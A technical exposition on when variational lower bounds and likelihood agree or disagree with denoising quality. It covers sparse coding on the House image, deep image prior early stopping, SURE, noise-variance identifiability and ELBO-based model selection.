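Let $E$ be the excess squared error at noise variance $t$, which is $t^2$ times the Fisher divergence there. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma = 1/t$, the factor $t^2$ cancels:

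$$\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, p) = \frac12 \int_0^{1/\sigma^2} E(\gamma)\, d\gamma.$$

*Mismatched estimation and relative entropy* (Verdú, 2009) establishes this for the integral over all signal-to-noise ratios. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (Aharoni and Pfister, 2026) derives the version for an integral that stops at a finite signal-to-noise ratio, which is needed here because the data already contain noise.

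If we plot the excess error against $\gamma$, the likelihood shortfall is half the area under the curve from zero to the actual signal-to-noise ratio. PSNR depends only on the curve's height at that ratio.

Area and height usually agree because much of the area lies near that end. Half of the range of $\gamma$ corresponds to noise variances between $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$. For House, where the noise standard deviation is 50, half of the range covers standard deviations from 50 to about 71, and three quarters covers those from 50 to 100. A model that denoises well at 50 will probably also do so at 60.

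The rest of the area comes from much heavier noise, which hides fine detail and leaves only coarse properties such as the average brightness of a patch. A model that gets the brightness slightly wrong can lose a lot of likelihood at these noise levels. Its reconstruction may still be good at the actual noise level, because it can estimate the brightness well enough from the noisy pixels.

The formula also allows a rough conversion between log-likelihood and decibels. Averaged over the range of $\gamma$, the excess error is $2\sigma^2$ times the shortfall in log-likelihood. The 0.02 dB between the best and worst House runs corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 in mean squared error, or 24 when summed over a 64-pixel patch. If the runs differed by that much at every noise level in the range, their log-likelihoods would differ by $24/(2 \times 2{,}500) \approx 0.005$ per patch.

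A difference in slack of the same size would cancel this. In the algorithm of Drefs and colleagues, such a difference arises if one run's lists of settings cover only 99.5% of the posterior probability and another's cover nearly all of it.

Such a gap in coverage barely changes the reconstruction. The algorithm averages only over the listed settings, so its estimate differs from the model's exact posterior mean by the probability of the unlisted settings times the distance between the two groups' average clean patches. If the unlisted settings have 0.5% of the probability and the distance is 20 brightness levels, the estimate is off by 0.1 levels. Slack too small to matter for the reconstruction can therefore still change the ranking of nearly equal runs.

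The formula holds on average, and a single image deviates from it by chance. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2011) quantifies this deviation for a scalar signal. The difference between the log-density ratio and half the accumulated excess error has a mean of zero and a variance of twice the KL divergence. If the shortfall adds up to 300 over many independent observations, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{600} \approx 24$, or about 8% of the shortfall. Overlapping patches are not independent, so the deviation for a real image would probably be larger.

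### A one-pixel example

A single pixel is enough to show both agreement and reversal. Let the clean value come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise variance be 0.25, which the model also uses. The model gets everything right except perhaps the signal variance, which it takes to be $s$. The noisy value truly has variance 1.25, but under the model it has variance $s + 0.25$. The expected log-likelihood is

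$$-\tfrac12 \log\big(2\pi(s+0.25)\big) - \frac{1.25}{2(s+0.25)}.$$

Tweedie's formula gives the reconstruction $\hat{x} = g\,y$ with $g = s/(s+0.25)$, so the model shrinks the noisy value towards zero. The expected squared error is $(1-g)^2 + 0.25\,g^2$, where the first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from the remaining noise.

| Modelled signal variance $s$ | Shrinkage factor $g$ | Expected log-likelihood | Expected squared error |
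|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | −1.608 | 0.222 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.800 | −1.531 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.889 | −1.602 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.923 | −1.701 | 0.219 |

The models with variances 0.5, 1 and 2 rank in the same order by likelihood and by error. But the models with variances 0.5 and 2 have almost the same likelihood, while the excess error is more than twice as large for the model with variance 0.5. The two orders no longer match when the model with variance 3 is included, because it has by far the lowest likelihood in the table but denoises slightly better than the model with variance 0.5.

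The excess error at other noise levels explains the reversal. A model that overestimates the signal variance relies too much on the noisy value, which does little harm when the noise is weak. When the noise variance is 1, the model with $s=3$ has an excess error of 0.125, against 0.056 for the model with $s=0.5$. When it is 4, the excess errors are 0.26 and 0.04. They are equal at a noise variance of 1/3. The actual noise variance, 0.25, is just below that, so PSNR is higher for $s=3$, but the likelihood also depends on the error at all higher noise levels, where this model performs poorly.

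The correct model is best on both measures, and this holds in general for known Gaussian noise, because a model that reproduces the true noisy density exactly has no shortfall and no excess error. Reversals occur only among incorrect models, which include every practical model of photographs.

### When all the candidates are wrong

Fitting by maximum likelihood can then produce a clearly inferior denoiser. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which half the observations have clean value 3 and noise variance 2, and the other half have clean value 0 and noise variance 8. The model incorrectly treats all clean values as draws from one Gaussian with variance 4, and training fits only that Gaussian's mean $m$.

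With plenty of data, maximum likelihood chooses $m = 2$, which gives a mean squared error of $11/6 \approx 1.83$. The error is lowest at $m = 0.6$, where it is $58/45 \approx 1.29$, an improvement of about 1.5 dB. Maximum likelihood gives the less noisy observations twice the weight because they are more informative about the mean. But the denoiser relies more on $m$ for the noisier observations, giving it a weight of two thirds in their estimates and one third in the others. If all observations had the same noise variance, both criteria would choose the same mean.

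When $\sigma^2$ is known, it is possible to estimate the squared error itself from noisy data, without going through the likelihood. For a single pixel value, write $u(y)$ for the derivative of $\log p(y)$ and $u'(y)$ for its own derivative. Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) for the posterior mean is

$$\mathrm{SURE} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[u(y_i)^2 + 2\,u'(y_i)\right].$$

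In the one-pixel example, the expected value of SURE equals the true error, 0.222 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.219 for $s = 3$, so it ranks the two models correctly. Minimising SURE is equivalent to score matching, which fits the gradient of a density instead of the density. *Unbiased risk estimation and scoring rules* (2011) noted the "striking similarity" of the two formulas. SURE is unbiased for a denoiser chosen before seeing the data. It can underestimate the error of a denoiser fitted to the same data, but Ghosh and colleagues show that this effect vanishes with enough observations if the class of models is not too flexible.

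They also ran simulations in which the noise varied from one observation to the next. Two of the methods, one using maximum likelihood and the other SURE, relied on the false assumption that the distribution of clean values was the same at every noise level. The SURE version had the lower error in all eight settings, except at small sample sizes in one of them.

SURE no longer had an advantage over maximum likelihood when the model could represent the true distribution. For Gaussian signals with variance 1 and noise of the same variance, maximum likelihood reached an error of 0.512 and SURE 0.514, while using the true distribution would have given 0.501. So the likelihood is a good guide to denoising as long as the model is nearly right.

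### When training also has to find the noise level

So far we have assumed that the noise variance is known. In the sparse coding models of Drefs and colleagues, training estimates it along with the dictionary. Tweedie's formula multiplies the gradient by the noise variance, so a model with the right gradient can still reconstruct inaccurately if its variance estimate is wrong.

Suppose we fit both the signal variance and the noise variance in the one-pixel example. The noisy value is Gaussian with a variance equal to their sum, so we can estimate only the sum, 1.25, from the data. Every way of splitting 1.25 between signal and noise has the same log-likelihood, −1.531, but different splits give very different reconstructions.

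| Modelled signal variance | Modelled noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

At one extreme the model treats everything as signal and returns the noisy value unchanged, and at the other it treats everything as noise and returns zero. The errors range from 0.20 to 1.00, a factor of five or 7 dB. Neither the bound nor the exact likelihood can rank these models, even with more data, because the two variances are not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values produce exactly the same distribution of data.

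The cost of a wrong noise variance has a simple form for any signal distribution. If the model has the right density for the noisy data but uses $\hat\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, the excess squared error is

$$(\hat\sigma^2 - \sigma^2)^2\, J,$$

where $J$ is the Fisher information of the noisy data. On House, the mean squared error of about 83 implies that $J$ is roughly 0.0004 per pixel. A run that estimated the noise standard deviation as 50.5 instead of 50 would then lose about 0.05 dB. An error of one percent in the noise level thus costs more than twice the whole spread of the five runs.

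The simplest remedy is to measure the noise separately and fix its variance in the model. In principle, the distribution of noisy data then determines that of the clean signals. Gaussian noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the signal's density by $e^{-\sigma^2 \omega^2/2}$ at frequency $\omega$. This factor is never zero, so one can divide it out. In practice, the division greatly magnifies small errors at high frequencies. However, computing the posterior mean does not require this division, because Tweedie's formula uses only the density of the noisy data.

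If the noise level is unknown, identifying it requires a model whose signals cannot look like Gaussian noise. For example, Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 is the sum of two independent Gaussian noises with variances of 0.10 and 0.15. A fully flexible signal model can count either part as signal without changing the distribution of the data, so noise variances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 would all fit the data equally well.

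Sparsity is one such restriction. Suppose the clean value is exactly zero 90% of the time and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 10. The signal variance is still 1 and the total variance still 1.25, but 90% of the measurements are pure noise. These form a narrow peak around zero, and the noise level can be estimated from its width. About 63% of all measurements lie within 0.5 of zero when the noise variance is 0.25, but only 48% would if the noise variance were 0.5 and the signal variance 0.75. A sparse model cannot treat some of the noise as signal, because its many exact zeros would no longer be zero.

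Low-dimensional structure has a similar effect. If clean 64-pixel patches vary in just 8 directions, the other 56 contain only noise, and the average variance in them estimates $\sigma^2$. Leong and colleagues assume that the images in a collection share a common low-dimensional structure. For linear models, they show that their method acts much like principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The House dictionary has 256 elements for 64 pixels and can span every direction, so separating signal from noise there depends on sparsity.

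These restrictions help only if the signal roughly satisfies them. Fine texture in grass or fabric may need many dictionary elements and look much like noise. A sparse model can then assign part of the texture to the noise, overestimate $\sigma^2$ and smooth the picture too much. This does not lower the likelihood if the resulting density fits the noisy data equally well.

### What the measurement does not record

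In denoising, the camera records every pixel, but in many other problems the data are $y = Ax + \varepsilon$, where the matrix $A$ describes a measurement that loses part of the image. Examples include MRI scans that skip some measurements and sparse radio measurements of a black hole. Changes to the image that leave $Ax$ unchanged form the null space of $A$. A matrix with a nonzero null space is called rank-deficient.

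The likelihood depends on the model only through the distribution it implies for $Ax$. Tweedie's formula changes accordingly, and its right-hand side now gives the posterior mean of the noiseless measurement:

$$\mathbb{E}[Ax \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(y).$$

So likelihood and squared error are still connected for the part of the image that the instrument records. In the null space, the reconstruction depends entirely on the model's assumptions.

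Two neighbouring pixels are enough for an example. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The camera measures only one of them, with noise variance 0.25. A model that assumes a correlation $r$ estimates the measured pixel as $0.8\,y$ and the missing one as $0.8\,r\,y$. The expected squared error for the missing pixel is

$$1 - 1.44\,r + 0.8\,r^2.$$

The error is 0.35 for a model with the correct correlation, 1 for a model that assumes no correlation, and 2.94 for one that assumes a correlation of −0.9. All three models have exactly the same likelihood, because the correlation doesn't affect the distribution of the measured pixel.

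Sprunck and colleagues point out that scores based on how well a reconstruction predicts the measurements have the same blind spot, and propose a different score for severely rank-deficient problems. They also warn that a prior learned from unrepresentative images can override the measurements where they carry little information, so the part of the reconstruction filled in by the prior may look detailed and convincing but be wrong.

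When measurements miss different parts of similar images, some can supply information that others lack. If the camera measured both pixels in some other pairs, the data would depend on the correlation, and the likelihood would be higher for models that get the correlation right. The method of Leong and colleagues uses this by letting each image in a collection have its own measurement operator while all the images share one generator. It needs at most about 150 images, but they must be similar enough for structure learned from one to apply to the others.

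## Choosing when to stop a run

On House, PSNR fell slightly near the end of training while the bound was still rising, so the last checkpoint had the highest bound but not the highest PSNR. The regret from keeping the last checkpoint is the drop in PSNR from its peak, which can be tiny or several decibels, depending on the method and the cause of the drop.

### How the bound can rise while the picture gets worse

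One possible cause is that the model learns the particular noise in its training data. Further training then raises the likelihood of the noisy photograph but lowers the likelihood of the same scene with new noise. The House model has enough parameters for this to happen. Its dictionary, strengths and switching probabilities amount to about 50,000 free parameters, and the image has only 65,536 pixels. The 62,001 patches all come from these pixels and overlap, so a single speck of noise can appear in 64 of them. Sparsity makes the model less likely to fit such specks but does not rule it out.

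The bound can also rise because the slack shrinks. Improving the approximate posterior $q$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, and improving the parameters guarantees only that the bound does not fall. In the earlier toy example, a single switch had $p(y,z{=}0) = 0.03$ and $p(y,z{=}1) = 0.01$, and $q$ put all its probability on $z{=}0$. If a parameter update changes these values to 0.032 and 0.004, the bound rises from $\ln 0.03 = -3.51$ to $\ln 0.032 = -3.44$, but the log-likelihood falls from $\ln 0.04 = -3.22$ to $\ln 0.036 = -3.32$. The slack shrinks because the posterior under the new parameters is closer to $q$.

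Late in training, even the half percentage point of coverage discussed in the previous section would be enough to hide a fall in likelihood as large as the estimated difference between the best and worst House runs.

A shrinking slack is harmless when the model is fixed. In one experiment, Leong and colleagues took generators already trained on clean digits, fitted only $q$ to a noisy digit, and kept the parameters with the best value of their bound-based score. The likelihood of a fixed generator cannot change, so a higher bound means that $q$ better approximates the generator's posterior.

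Finally, the likelihood may improve, even on new data, without reducing squared error. Because the likelihood also counts denoising errors at heavier noise levels, late training could improve the coarse brightness of patches while losing a little detail. The estimated noise variance could also drift, which would change the reconstruction even if the density of the noisy data stayed the same.

Overlapping patches add another reason. The likelihood scores every patch separately, but PSNR measures the picture after averaging up to 64 estimates of each pixel. If each estimate has mean squared error $e$ and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, a plain average of 64 has error

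$$e\left(r + \frac{1-r}{64}\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $e$ improves from 150 to 148 while $r$ rises from 0.55 to 0.57. Every patch is slightly better, but the picture's error rises from 83.6 to 85.4, a loss of about 0.1 dB.

Drefs and colleagues think the late fall in PSNR on House is likely due to an imperfect correlation between PSNR and the likelihood. The fall is consistent with this explanation, since the likelihood measures something other than squared error. It would also be consistent with the model fitting noise, which raises the likelihood of the training data, but they do not discuss that possibility. They add that it "cannot be excluded" that the likelihood fell while its lower bound rose.

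### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can distinguish these causes by freezing the parameters of two checkpoints, one from the PSNR peak and one from the end of the run, and comparing them on a test image.

The first step is to get a tighter estimate of the likelihood. In the House model, this means searching for more settings per patch, perhaps 6,000 instead of 60. A longer list only adds positive terms to the sum, so the new value lies between the old bound and the true log-likelihood. If the value hardly changes when the list grows further, it is probably close to the true log-likelihood. However, the value would also be stable if the search kept missing the same settings, so the search is worth repeating from different starting lists.

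The next step is to add fresh noise to the clean test image, using the same noise for both checkpoints, and compute the same tight estimate for the new noisy patches. This requires a new search for the lists, because each list is specific to one patch.

| Cause of the late fall in PSNR | Bound on training data | Tight estimate on training data | Tight estimate on fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the noise | Rises | Rises | Falls |
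| The slack shrinks | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| The likelihood rewards something else | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Several causes can act at once, so a real run may not match any one row. The cause in the last row is inferred only by elimination. A simulation with a known truth can test for that cause directly, because the researcher can draw unlimited new data and compute the best possible reconstruction.

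Drefs and colleagues built data to check that training recovers the correct dictionary, and the same data would suit a test of whether likelihood and squared error disagree. Each data set contained 5,000 small, noisy images, made by switching ten horizontal and vertical bars on at random. Ten switches have only 1,024 settings, so a computer can sum over all of them and calculate the exact likelihood instead of a lower bound. If the likelihood of new data and the squared error both rise during a run, a loose bound can't explain the disagreement. The fitted model should be too simple for the data, for instance one that only turns bars on or off when the true bars also vary in strength, because a model close to the truth does well on both measures.

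The House experiment recorded only the bound and PSNR, so the cause of its late fall remains open.

### Deep image prior

Noise fitting causes a much larger fall in deep image prior, a method that Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced in 2018. It fits a neural network to a single corrupted image, without any other training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, describe how it works. The network $G_\theta$ receives a random input $z$, which usually stays fixed, and outputs a picture $G_\theta(z)$. For denoising, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

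$$\lVert y - G_\theta(z) \rVert^2.$$

If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, minimising this loss is the same as maximising $\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x = G_\theta(z)$ is the network's output. The objective therefore resembles the first term of the lower bound alone, with no prior to penalise copying the noise. The network usually has many more weights than the picture has pixels and can reproduce any picture, so the loss is lowest when the output equals the noisy image.

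The method works because the network learns the image content much faster than the noise. PSNR rises to a peak, then falls as the network starts to fit the noise, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call "early-learning-then-overfitting".

A linear approximation to the network shows why this happens. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the picture splits into separate patterns that training fits independently. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of the remaining misfit in pattern $i$ that each step removes. If the initial output is negligible, and $x_i$ and $n_i$ are the amounts of signal and noise in that pattern, the squared error after $t$ steps is

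$$\sum_i \left[(1-a_i)^t x_i - \left(1-(1-a_i)^t\right) n_i\right]^2.$$

The first part inside the brackets is signal the network has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has already learned. In convolutional networks, smooth patterns tend to have large $a_i$ and fine ones small $a_i$. Most of the signal in photographs is in smooth patterns, whereas noise is spread over both smooth and fine ones.

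Suppose the smooth patterns contribute 1,000 to the mean squared signal and 100 to the noise variance, while the fine patterns contribute 50 to the signal and 2,400 to the noise. Each step removes 1% of the remaining misfit in the smooth patterns and 0.01% in the fine ones. If signal and noise are uncorrelated, the averages are as follows.

| Iteration | Loss against the noisy image | Squared error against the clean image | PSNR (dB) |
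|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,550 | 1,050 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 2,549 | 223 | 24.6 |
| 250 | 2,338 | 140 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,006 | 163 | 26.0 |
| 10,000 | 332 | 1,066 | 17.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 2,500 | 14.2 |

The loss falls throughout the run, so it can't be used to tell when reconstruction quality peaks. In real runs, Wang and colleagues found no correlation between the trends of the loss and PSNR.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that, for a simple two-layer network and a sufficiently smooth signal, the error stays below a limit that first falls and then rises in this way. Practical networks are deeper and their weights can move far from the starting values, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental.

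The sparse coding model on House also trained on a single noisy image, but its reconstruction quality fell so little late in training that Drefs and colleagues used an enlarged inset to show it. Their model represents all the patches with one shared dictionary, its prior penalizes each active element, and its noise term can absorb what the dictionary doesn't fit. These features probably account for much of the difference, although no experiment has compared the two methods with and without them on the same image.

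### Why a fixed stopping time does not work

Many users of deep image prior choose the number of iterations in advance. Leong and colleagues ran deep image prior for a shorter and a longer time on several image collections and compared both results with their own method, which fits one generator to a whole collection. Training times are in epochs, or passes through the data.

| Images | Epochs of deep image prior | PSNR after shorter run (dB) | PSNR after longer run (dB) | Their own method (dB) |
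|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten eights | 100 and 300 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.1 |
| Face A | 100 and 300 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Face B | 100 and 300 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Simulated black hole M87\* | 1,000 and 3,000 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |

Training for 300 epochs instead of 100 multiplied the squared error on the digits by about 3.5 but reduced it by 17% on face B, so neither stopping point was best for both.

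The noise level explains part of the difference. The digits contained about twice as much noise power as signal power, while the faces had about 30 times as much signal as noise. Strong noise does more damage as soon as the network begins to fit it, so the best stopping point comes earlier. But the two faces had about the same noise level and still changed in opposite directions. Two stopping times per collection are also too few to locate the peak, which may lie before, between or after them.

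Stopping times varied widely when Wang and colleagues applied their stopping rule, described below, to a modified deep image prior on 68 photographs. The rule stopped the runs after an average of 3,962 iterations at a noise standard deviation of 15 and 1,548 at 50. The standard deviations across photographs were 2,506 and 1,939 iterations. These are the points the rule selected, not the true peaks, but a fixed number of iterations would have been a poor substitute for the rule, even at a known noise level.

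### A bound-based method without early stopping

Leong and colleagues state that their method "does not overfit and does not require early stopping". They maximise a score based on the lower bound and give each image its own distribution over the generator's 40 latent variables.

Their best evidence is the length of training. They trained for 99,000 epochs in every case, without adjusting the number to the data, and still obtained a higher PSNR than either version of deep image prior on all four collections. A collapse like the one on the digits would have shown up by then.

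A good final result does not rule out a better earlier checkpoint, though. A drop in PSNR of half a decibel late in training would be consistent with all the final figures in the table. Leong and colleagues report their method's PSNR at the end of training and say only that they did not notice overfitting. Testing that claim requires PSNR at many checkpoints, as Drefs and colleagues recorded for House.

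An experiment with dropout gives some indirect support. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which often reduces overfitting. On face A, Leong and colleagues reached a PSNR of 27.0 dB with dropout and 27.2 dB without it, although the pictures without it had more visible artefacts. So the method did not need dropout to prevent a fall in PSNR. But this was a weak test, because the dropout rate was only one in 10,000.

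Another reason for caution is that the generator, a Deep Decoder, may overfit. Leong and colleagues cite work reporting that this type of network avoids overfitting when it has few enough parameters. But Wang and colleagues tested it and other restricted versions of deep image prior on single images, and concluded that in practice none is free from overfitting, especially when the noise is strong. The right amount of restriction depends on the type and level of noise, which users often do not know. Even when a restriction works, it may delay the peak until the last iterations, which takes ten or more times as much computation as reaching the peak in the original method.

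Sharing one generator among 95 or 150 images restricts the model more than fitting a new network to each image, because fitting the noise in one image rarely helps fit another. This protection against fitting noise should weaken in small collections. Leong and colleagues also denoised a set of only five digits, where a test of their claim would be most informative.

A shrinking gap between the bound and the likelihood could also cause a late fall in their method. To save memory, they restrict the approximate posterior of each image to a Gaussian, which they expect to widen this gap. A wider gap would let the bound rise further without any gain in likelihood.

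The available results support the claim that the method does not collapse during very long training on collections of about this size, but they do not show that the last checkpoint is the best one.

### Stopping by the running variance

Wang and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that uses neither the clean image nor the noise level. It measures how much the reconstruction changes from one iteration to the next, in four steps:

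1. After each training iteration, store the new reconstruction and keep only the latest $W = 100$.
2. Compute the running variance, which is the average squared distance of these reconstructions from their own mean.
3. If the variance is the lowest so far, save the newest reconstruction.
4. If 1,000 iterations pass without a new minimum, stop and return the saved reconstruction.

With $x^t$ for the reconstruction at iteration $t$ and $\bar{x}$ for the mean of the window that starts there, the variance is

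$$\mathrm{VAR}(t) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} \lVert x^{t+w} - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

The idea is that the reconstruction changes rapidly while the network learns the image's content, so the variance starts high and drops. Near the PSNR peak, the reconstructions should cluster around the clean image. When the network begins to fit noise, they move away from it again and the variance should rise. The lowest variance would then mark the best reconstruction.

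The storage and the variance calculation increased the time per iteration by about two thirds. A version that replaces the window with exponentially weighted averages increased it by less than 1% and chose slightly better stopping points.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 1,024 noisy photographs from a denoising competition. The chosen reconstruction was on average 0.92 dB below the best one in the same run. This gap, called the regret, exceeded 2 dB for fewer than 5% of the images. They also tested 30 MRI cases, using an eighth of the usual scanner measurements and a network similar to the Deep Decoder. The average regret there was 0.23 dB. Stopping rules based on scores of how natural a picture looks did much worse, with regret that could exceed 10 dB.

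The rule rests on the assumption that the variance is lowest when the error is lowest. An exact identity shows what this assumption leaves out. If $x$ is the clean image, then

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} \lVert x^{t+w} - x \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{x} - x \rVert^2 + \mathrm{VAR}(t).$$

The average error in the window is the error of the mean picture plus the running variance, but the rule measures only the variance. If all 100 reconstructions lack the same fine texture, the missing texture adds to the error but not to the variance. Even a run that converged to a completely wrong picture would have a variance near zero.

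The theory behind the rule is also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that in the linear approximation, with a small enough step size, the running variance only falls. In the numerical example above, PSNR peaks near iteration 250, but the variance never reaches a valley because each step changes the picture less than the one before. They also show that the variance stays below a limit that falls and then rises, but the variance itself need not follow that shape. The valleys they observed in real runs must therefore come from something the linear approximation omits, possibly larger changes in the network or the jitter of the optimiser.

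For the rule to work, the variance must have a single clear valley, the valley must coincide with the PSNR peak, and the algorithm must find it. With some restricted versions of deep image prior, the variance had several valleys, and the rule stopped at the wrong one. A smaller learning rate smoothed the curve and reduced the regret.

The rule can stop too early on images with a lot of fine detail. It did so on "Baboon", a standard test photograph full of fur, where the variance reached its first valley after the network had learned the smooth parts, while PSNR was still rising because the fur took longer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found the same weakness on a set of city photographs, where the average regret was 2.75 dB even with a window of 1,000 iterations instead of 100.

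An average regret of 0.92 dB is good when training to the end would lose five or ten decibels, but poor for a model like the one on House, whose quality falls far less late in training. A user of such a model is probably better off keeping the last checkpoint, unless a simulation with similar data shows a large late fall.

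## Choosing between different models

Restarts of one model approximate similar posteriors, so the gaps between their variational lower bounds and the log marginal likelihood mostly cancel when a user compares the bounds. These gaps may not cancel between different models, because their posteriors differ.

Suppose model A has a log-likelihood of −100 and a slack of 5, while model B has a log-likelihood of −103 and a slack of 1. Their bounds are −105 and −104, so model B has the higher bound even though model A gives the data about 20 times the probability density ($e^3 \approx 20$).

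The slack in the bound can be consistently larger for one model than for another, which biases the comparison. A model with more hidden causes usually has more ways to explain the same patch, so its posterior contains dependencies that a simple $q$ misses. A larger image does not remove this bias, because every patch adds its own slack. A difference of 0.01 per patch adds up to 620 over the 62,001 patches of the House image.

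The model with the higher bound has a likelihood at least as high as that bound, so the ranking can be wrong only if the other model's slack exceeds the difference between the bounds. This is possible in the example, where model B's bound is higher by 1 and model A has a slack of 5. Extra computation is therefore best used to tighten the lower of the two bounds.

### Putting the bounds on one scale

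Two programs can report very different bounds for the same model if they scale the data differently. Dividing the brightness values of a 64-pixel patch by 255 multiplies the density by $255^{64}$. This raises the log-likelihood by $64 \ln 255 \approx 355$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), although the reconstruction is the same picture in different units.

Some programs also leave out constants that do not affect training. For 64 pixels and a noise standard deviation of 50, the term $-\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ is about −309. Omitting it does not affect the comparison if both programs do so and both models use the same fixed noise level. If training estimates $\sigma$, the term is no longer a constant.

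A difference in the number of latent variables can cause a similar error. Leong and colleagues sometimes build $q$ by transforming Gaussian noise, and they leave the entropy of that noise, 1.42 nats per latent variable, out of the optimisation. Omitting it from the final scores would not affect a comparison between generators with 16 latent variables each, but it would shift a comparison between one with 16 and one with 40 by 34 nats.

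Bounds from models with different patch sizes are also not directly comparable, because they are computed on different data. Pure noise with a standard deviation of 50 has an expected log density of about −341 for a 64-pixel patch and −768 for a 144-pixel patch. Dividing by the number of pixels removes this difference, but the values are still not equivalent, because a larger patch contains more neighbours from which to predict each pixel.

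A simple check is to score the same patches of pure noise with both programs, using a model with no signal. Both should give the same number.

### Paying for extra parameters

The bound for House uses the fitted parameters. A dictionary of 256 elements can match one of 64 by never activating the other 192, so its highest possible bound is at least as high. Choosing by this bound would favour the larger dictionary even if the extra elements only fitted noise.

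Two older criteria, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in effect subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The penalty is 1 for AIC and half the logarithm of the number of data points for BIC. Going from 64 to 256 elements adds $192 \times 64 = 12{,}288$ dictionary entries. If the overlapping patches counted as independent, AIC would subtract 0.2 nats per patch for these entries and BIC about 1.1. According to *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2018), AIC is meant for choosing models that predict well, whereas BIC is better suited to recovering the true model.

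Bayesian model selection obtains a penalty by treating the parameters $\theta$ as unknown and averaging over their prior:

$$p(y \mid M) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta.$$

This is the marginal likelihood of model $M$, also called the evidence. If a model has many parameters, usually only a small part of its prior fits the data well, which lowers the average. A variational bound on the marginal likelihood requires a distribution $q(\theta)$ over the parameters and contains the term $-\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid M))$, which becomes more negative as the data determine more parameters more precisely.

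### A guarantee for large samples

In a 2017 review of variational inference, Blei and colleagues wrote that "selecting based on a bound is not justified in theory". Chérief-Abdellatif then proved a guarantee for bounds on the marginal likelihood. Each model $K$ has a prior $\Pi_K$ over its parameters and a prior probability $\pi_K$. Its score is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(K) = \max_{q}\left\{\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \Pi_K)\right\},$$

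and the method selects the model with the highest $\mathrm{ELBO}(K) + \log \pi_K$. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of the data. The ordinary bound has $\alpha = 1$.

The theorem assumes that the $n$ data points are independent draws from one distribution and that some model $K_0$ contains this distribution. It also assumes that the approximating family for $K_0$ includes a distribution $q$ over parameters that satisfies two bounds. The KL divergence from the truth, averaged over parameters drawn from $q$, must be at most $r_n$, and the divergence of $q$ from the prior must be at most $n r_n$. In other words, the family must be able to concentrate near the true parameters, and the prior must not make them too improbable.

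The loss is then the average Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, between the selected model's distributions and the truth. Its expected value is at most

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r_n + \frac{\log(1/\pi_{K_0})}{n(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $r_n$ goes to zero as the data grow, so does the loss. The second term accounts for not knowing the right model in advance. With ten equally probable models, 1,000 data points and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is only 0.005.

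A second theorem drops the assumption that one model is correct. Each model's limit then includes the smallest divergence from the truth that the model can achieve, and the selected model does as well as the lowest of these limits. Chérief-Abdellatif applies the method to principal component analysis with a known noise variance. If the signal varies in $K_0$ directions among $d$ measurements, the loss shrinks in proportion to $d K_0 \log(dn)/n$.

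The guarantee concerns the distribution of the data, and the selected $K$ can still differ from $K_0$. The distribution is a reasonable target for denoising with known Gaussian noise, because the density of the noisy data determines the posterior mean.

Image models like the one for House fall outside the theorem for several reasons. Overlapping patches are not independent, and the theorem's upper bound on the loss becomes infinite as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The theorem's score also uses the exact likelihood for any given parameters, so $q$ approximates only the posterior over a fixed number of parameters, and the resulting slack per data point can vanish as the data grow. In sparse coding, $q$ also approximates the posterior over every patch's switches, and the slack per patch from this remains however many patches there are.

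The bound is often used to choose the number of groups in a mixture model, which describes data as a blend of $K$ groups. Wang, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Variational Inference for Mixed Data Mixture Models*, applied such a model to middle-aged men in a US health survey, using measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol along with smoking status. They tried 3 to 12 groups. The bound was highest for four, but they kept ten because they wanted finer medical subgroups and a comparison with earlier work. Two of the ten groups had very small weights. The number of groups that best describes a distribution may not be the most useful number for planning health care.

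In a mixture model with $K$ groups, renumbering the groups changes nothing, so the posterior has $K!$ equivalent peaks. If these are well separated and $q$ covers only one of them, the slack includes $\ln K!$, which is 3.2 nats for four groups and 15.1 for ten. This lowers the bound more for larger models, and adding $\ln K!$ to each bound corrects for it.

### Ten digit models and one noisy digit

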